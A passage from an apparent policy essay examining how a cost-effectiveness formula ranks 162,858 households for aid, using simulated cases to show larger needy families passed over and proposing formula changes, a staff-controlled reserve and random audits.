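If staff start at the top of the queue and stop when the money runs out, they will never look at most of those 162,858 households, so the machine's ranking determines the outcome for them. Spending ten minutes on each needy household's file would take about 45,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 25 people. An unfunded household may even be worse off than one that gets a refusal, because nobody sends it a letter, gives it a reason or tells it how to appeal.

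A low rank is in effect a rejection unless more money is coming soon or a person will consider the household before the money is gone. The court took a similar view of credit scores in the Schufa ruling. Defenders of the design can reply that with this budget most households would go without under any method. That is true, but it would be just as true if the machine sent out 162,858 refusals, which Nowak's rule forbids.

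The order of the queue also matters, and it depends on cost as well as need. The system scores each household's need, then funds the plans that achieve the most per dollar. Only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest scores got any help. The other 616 were about as needy, but the typical one had basic costs 55 percent higher, mainly because larger households need more money. The formula gives equal value to closing the same relative gap whether a household has two members or eight.

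Nowak compares three of the simulated households. The first ranked fourth for need and got a plan costing $125. The second ranked 281st and got nothing, although it had an even larger gap between its income and its needs. The third ranked 221,544th and was only about 6 percent short of its basic needs, but it got help because closing the gap cost just $40. Nobody has yet trained the model on real people's judgements, but the simulation still shows what the formula does. Nowak says the people working through the queue need to know how it behaves.

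A reviewer could insist on helping the household in 281st place. Under Nowak's cost rules, covering half its gap for three months, as the system did for the household in fourth place, would cost about $450. The average plan costs about $109, so the reviewer would have to drop roughly four other households. Overriding the system in one case therefore also redistributes aid among households. If the reviewer reads only the large family's file, the four others lose their aid without anyone having considered them.

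It would be better to fix a general problem like this in the formula. The aid agency's board could decide that closing a gap for eight people counts more than closing a gap for two, publish the change and rerun the queue. Reviewers could then focus on facts that the formula misses, such as a father who has just died or a relative who has started sending money.

The agency could also hold back a tenth of the budget, enough for about 11,000 average plans, and let staff award it to households below the line. Staff could find some of these households by letting people ask for a review, but those who ask may not be the ones in greatest need, so staff could also visit a random sample of 1,000 unfunded households. If they concluded that 200 of these should have come ahead of households that got aid, the agency could estimate that about 32,000 households in all were wrongly passed over. That is far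 more than the reserve could pay for, so the agency would have to change the ranking before it spent the rest of the money.
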